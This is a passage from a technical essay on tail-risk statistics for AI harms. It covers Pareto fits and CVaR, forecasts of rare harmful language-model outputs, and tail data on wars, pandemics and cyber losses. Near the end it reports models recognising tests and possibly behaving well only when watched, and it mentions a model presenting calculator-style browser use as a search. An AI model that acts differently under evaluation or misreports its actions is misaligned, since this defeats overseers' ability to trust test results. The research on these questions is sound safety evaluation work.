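For a heavy tail, ξ is one divided by the tail index, so an index of 2 means ξ = 0.5. (Some authors call ξ itself the tail index.) Far out in the tail, VaR is much larger than σ and u, so CVaR is about VaR/(1 − ξ), the same multiple of VaR as for a Pareto cost. This multiple rises from 2 to 10 as ξ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, and the mean and CVaR are infinite once ξ reaches 1.

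Suppose 500 of 10,000 test episodes cost more than 50, and the fitted scale is 30. The table shows how much the results depend on the shape parameter.

| Shape ξ | VaR, worst 1 in 1,000 | CVaR, worst 1 in 1,000 | VaR, worst 1 in a million | CVaR, worst 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 414 | 839 | about 13,400 | about 26,800 |
| 0.7 | 670 | 2,216 | about 83,400 | about 278,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,144 | 11,287 | about 565,000 | about 5.6 million |

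For large samples, the standard error of the ξ fitted to k excesses is about (1 + ξ)/√k. With 500 excesses and an estimate of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.85. With 50, it runs from about 0.23 to 1.17, which is too wide to tell whether the mean is finite (ξ < 1).

### Correcting the bias and checking the fit

A higher threshold leaves fewer excesses and makes the estimates noisier, while a lower one can bias the estimates by including ordinary costs that may not follow the generalised Pareto distribution. Troop and colleagues correct for the bias caused by the mismatch between the fitted curve and the true tail, and by the resulting errors in ξ and σ. They estimate how quickly the true tail approaches the Pareto shape and use that estimate to adjust the parameters and the final CVaR.

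They tested the correction on simulated costs from three families of heavy-tailed distributions, with samples of 5,000 to 50,000 and α = 0.002. With 50,000 costs, a simple average would use only the worst 100. The corrected method's average thresholds lay between the 80th and 96th percentiles, leaving 2,000 to 10,000 costs above the threshold. Its typical error was smaller than that of the simple average and the uncorrected method, except in a few cases at the smallest sample size. For most distributions, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true CVaR nearly 95% of the time. For one distribution whose tail approached the Pareto shape slowly, the intervals contained it only 73% of the time, even with 50,000 costs.

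An analyst can check a fit in several ways:

- *Goodness-of-fit tests.* Troop and colleagues use a series of these to choose the threshold.
- *Stability.* Above a suitable threshold, the estimate of ξ should change little as the threshold rises.
- *Mean excess.* The average excess over u should rise in a straight line as u rises, with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). For an exponential tail, the line is flat. This check makes sense only if the mean is finite.
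- *Held-out data.* A curve fitted to some of the episodes should predict how often the others exceed a higher level.

All four checks use observed costs, so they can reveal a bad fit within the data but cannot confirm that the same curve holds for costs a thousand times larger.

### Forecasting rare outputs from language models

A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer to it shows a given behaviour. A query that produced no harmful answer in testing can still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000.

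The forecast extrapolates from the riskiest queries. The method transforms each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Suppose −log p is 16 for the riskiest 1 in 100 queries (p is about 1 in 9 million) and 8 for the riskiest 1 in 1,000 (1 in 3,000). The line then predicts 4 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 (1 in 55) and 2 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000 (1 in 7).

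The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The researchers applied the tail method to samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

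Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled many answers to each query and looked for a keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. The forecasts in that test had an average error of only 0.17 powers of ten. All the forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and none extended beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test.

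In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed to measure the elicitation probability. They first sent five models the same 313 harmful requests, repeating each request 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over the 10,000 attempts.

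Their method, *importance sampling*, draws answers from an unsafe version of the model, made by altering the model's internal activity. It then weights each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to write it compared with the unsafe version. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. With only 500 to 1,000 samples, the method generally matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. But if the original model occasionally produces a kind of harm that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low.

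Small changes in wording could greatly change the estimated risk. Another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. The split was random, so versions of the same request could appear in both parts, which makes this easier than forecasting for entirely new requests.

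Both studies estimate the probability of a harmful output, but not how much harm it does in the world, which also depends on who reads it, what they do with it and what other safeguards exist. Scoring by a keyword or a yes-or-no judgment counts every harmful answer as equally severe, so neither study can estimate the CVaR of real losses.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring severity by scoring how long or repetitive an answer is. Its method keeps the prompts with the worst answers, searches for similar prompts with answers at least as bad, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution,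 and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

OpenAI has tested forecasts of model misbehaviour against actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, replaced its last answer with one from the new model, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. OpenAI acknowledges in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

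### How heavy are the tails of real harms?

Data on wars show how slowly a tail can fall. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) uses records of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed about 16.6 million. The fitted exponent for the largest wars is 1.53 ± 0.07. This is the exponent of the probability density. The chance of exceeding a given size falls one power more slowly, so the tail index is about 0.53. With that index, about 30% of the wars above any large size would be more than ten times that size.

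The tail index also depends on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports density exponents of 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars and about 2.5 for individual attacks or battles within a war. Subtracting one gives tail indices of 0.5 to 0.7 and about 1.5, so the fitted mean is infinite for wars but finite for the attacks or battles within them. An analyst of AI incidents would also have to choose whether to count each harmful action or the whole chain of harm as one event.

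According to *Forecasting* (2020), the infinite mean is only apparent, because no war can kill more people than exist. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) builds this limit into the estimate by stretching the scale so that the world's population corresponds to infinity, fitting a tail on the new scale and converting the result back. For 565 conflicts since the year 1, the resulting mean death toll is finite but at least 1.5 times the recorded average.

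Heavy tails also make it hard to tell whether risk is falling. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) points out that when the mean or variance is infinite, a long period with few large wars can look like a trend towards peace even if the underlying risk has not changed. If the costs of AI disasters had such a tail, a few years without a large one would be similarly weak evidence that the risk had fallen.

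Researchers disagree about the shape of the tail for pandemic deaths. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, analysed deaths over the past 2,500 years and found an extremely heavy tail. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts the tail index clearly below 1 and concludes that risk managers should not rely on the expected number of deaths. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalysed the same data and found them inconclusive, since distributions without a Pareto-like tail could fit equally well. Some of those distributions could have a finite mean.

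A related dispute concerns COVID-19 superspreading, where one person or gathering infects many others. Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2023) found in *Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission using discrete generalized Pareto distributions* that the tail may be heavy, but much less so than recent work had suggested. They caution against pooling COVID-19 data with data on the earlier SARS virus, which had a heavier tail. Pooling incidents from different AI systems could mislead in the same way.

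Chen and Wang collected estimates for cyber losses and nuclear accidents with tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7, which correspond to a ξ of about 1.4 to 1.7. The formula for CVaR does not apply at those values, so an analyst has to justify a ceiling on losses or use a measure that does not need a mean. The estimates may not apply to other industrial accidents, where the largest possible release of energy or toxic material may be smaller.

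Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm from AI, many of them from the press. To fit a tail, an analyst would need the size of each loss on a common scale. The method uses only costs above the threshold, so the collection could omit minor incidents, but it would need nearly all of the incidents above the threshold. To turn the result into a risk per decision, the analyst would also need to know how many decisions the systems made. The language-model studies estimate how often harmful outputs occur, but not the losses that follow.

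### When the tests do not resemble deployment

Every method so far assumes that the test data come from the conditions the system will face. OpenAI warns that a new tool, a world event or a more capable model can change how people use the system. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, changes in users' conversations caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold, and the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. The earlier tests of reward models, where reward tails were heavier under attack, suggest that attackers could change the conditions much more.

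A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.4% for real traffic and 5.1% for simulated traffic. If a model always behaves well when it detects a test, three million clean trials provide no more evidence about deployment than one. Kaur similarly argues that results are not independent evidence if they all depend on one such choice by the model. Realistic tests reduce this problem, but a model could still respond to a cue the testers have not noticed.

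Unprecedented harms are even harder to estimate. Suppose a system's everyday costs are exponential with a mean of 2, and a separate fault causes a loss of 10 million once in a million episodes. Ten thousand tests have a 99% chance of missing the fault. If they miss it, the everyday costs would pass every check of fit, and extrapolation would put the cost exceeded once in 10 million episodes at about 32, when it is actually 10 million. Changing the threshold or correcting for bias would not help, because the everyday costs contain no information about the fault. The designer would have to look for it by other means, such as tracing how parts of the system could fail together, and then add its estimated probability and cost to the analysis.
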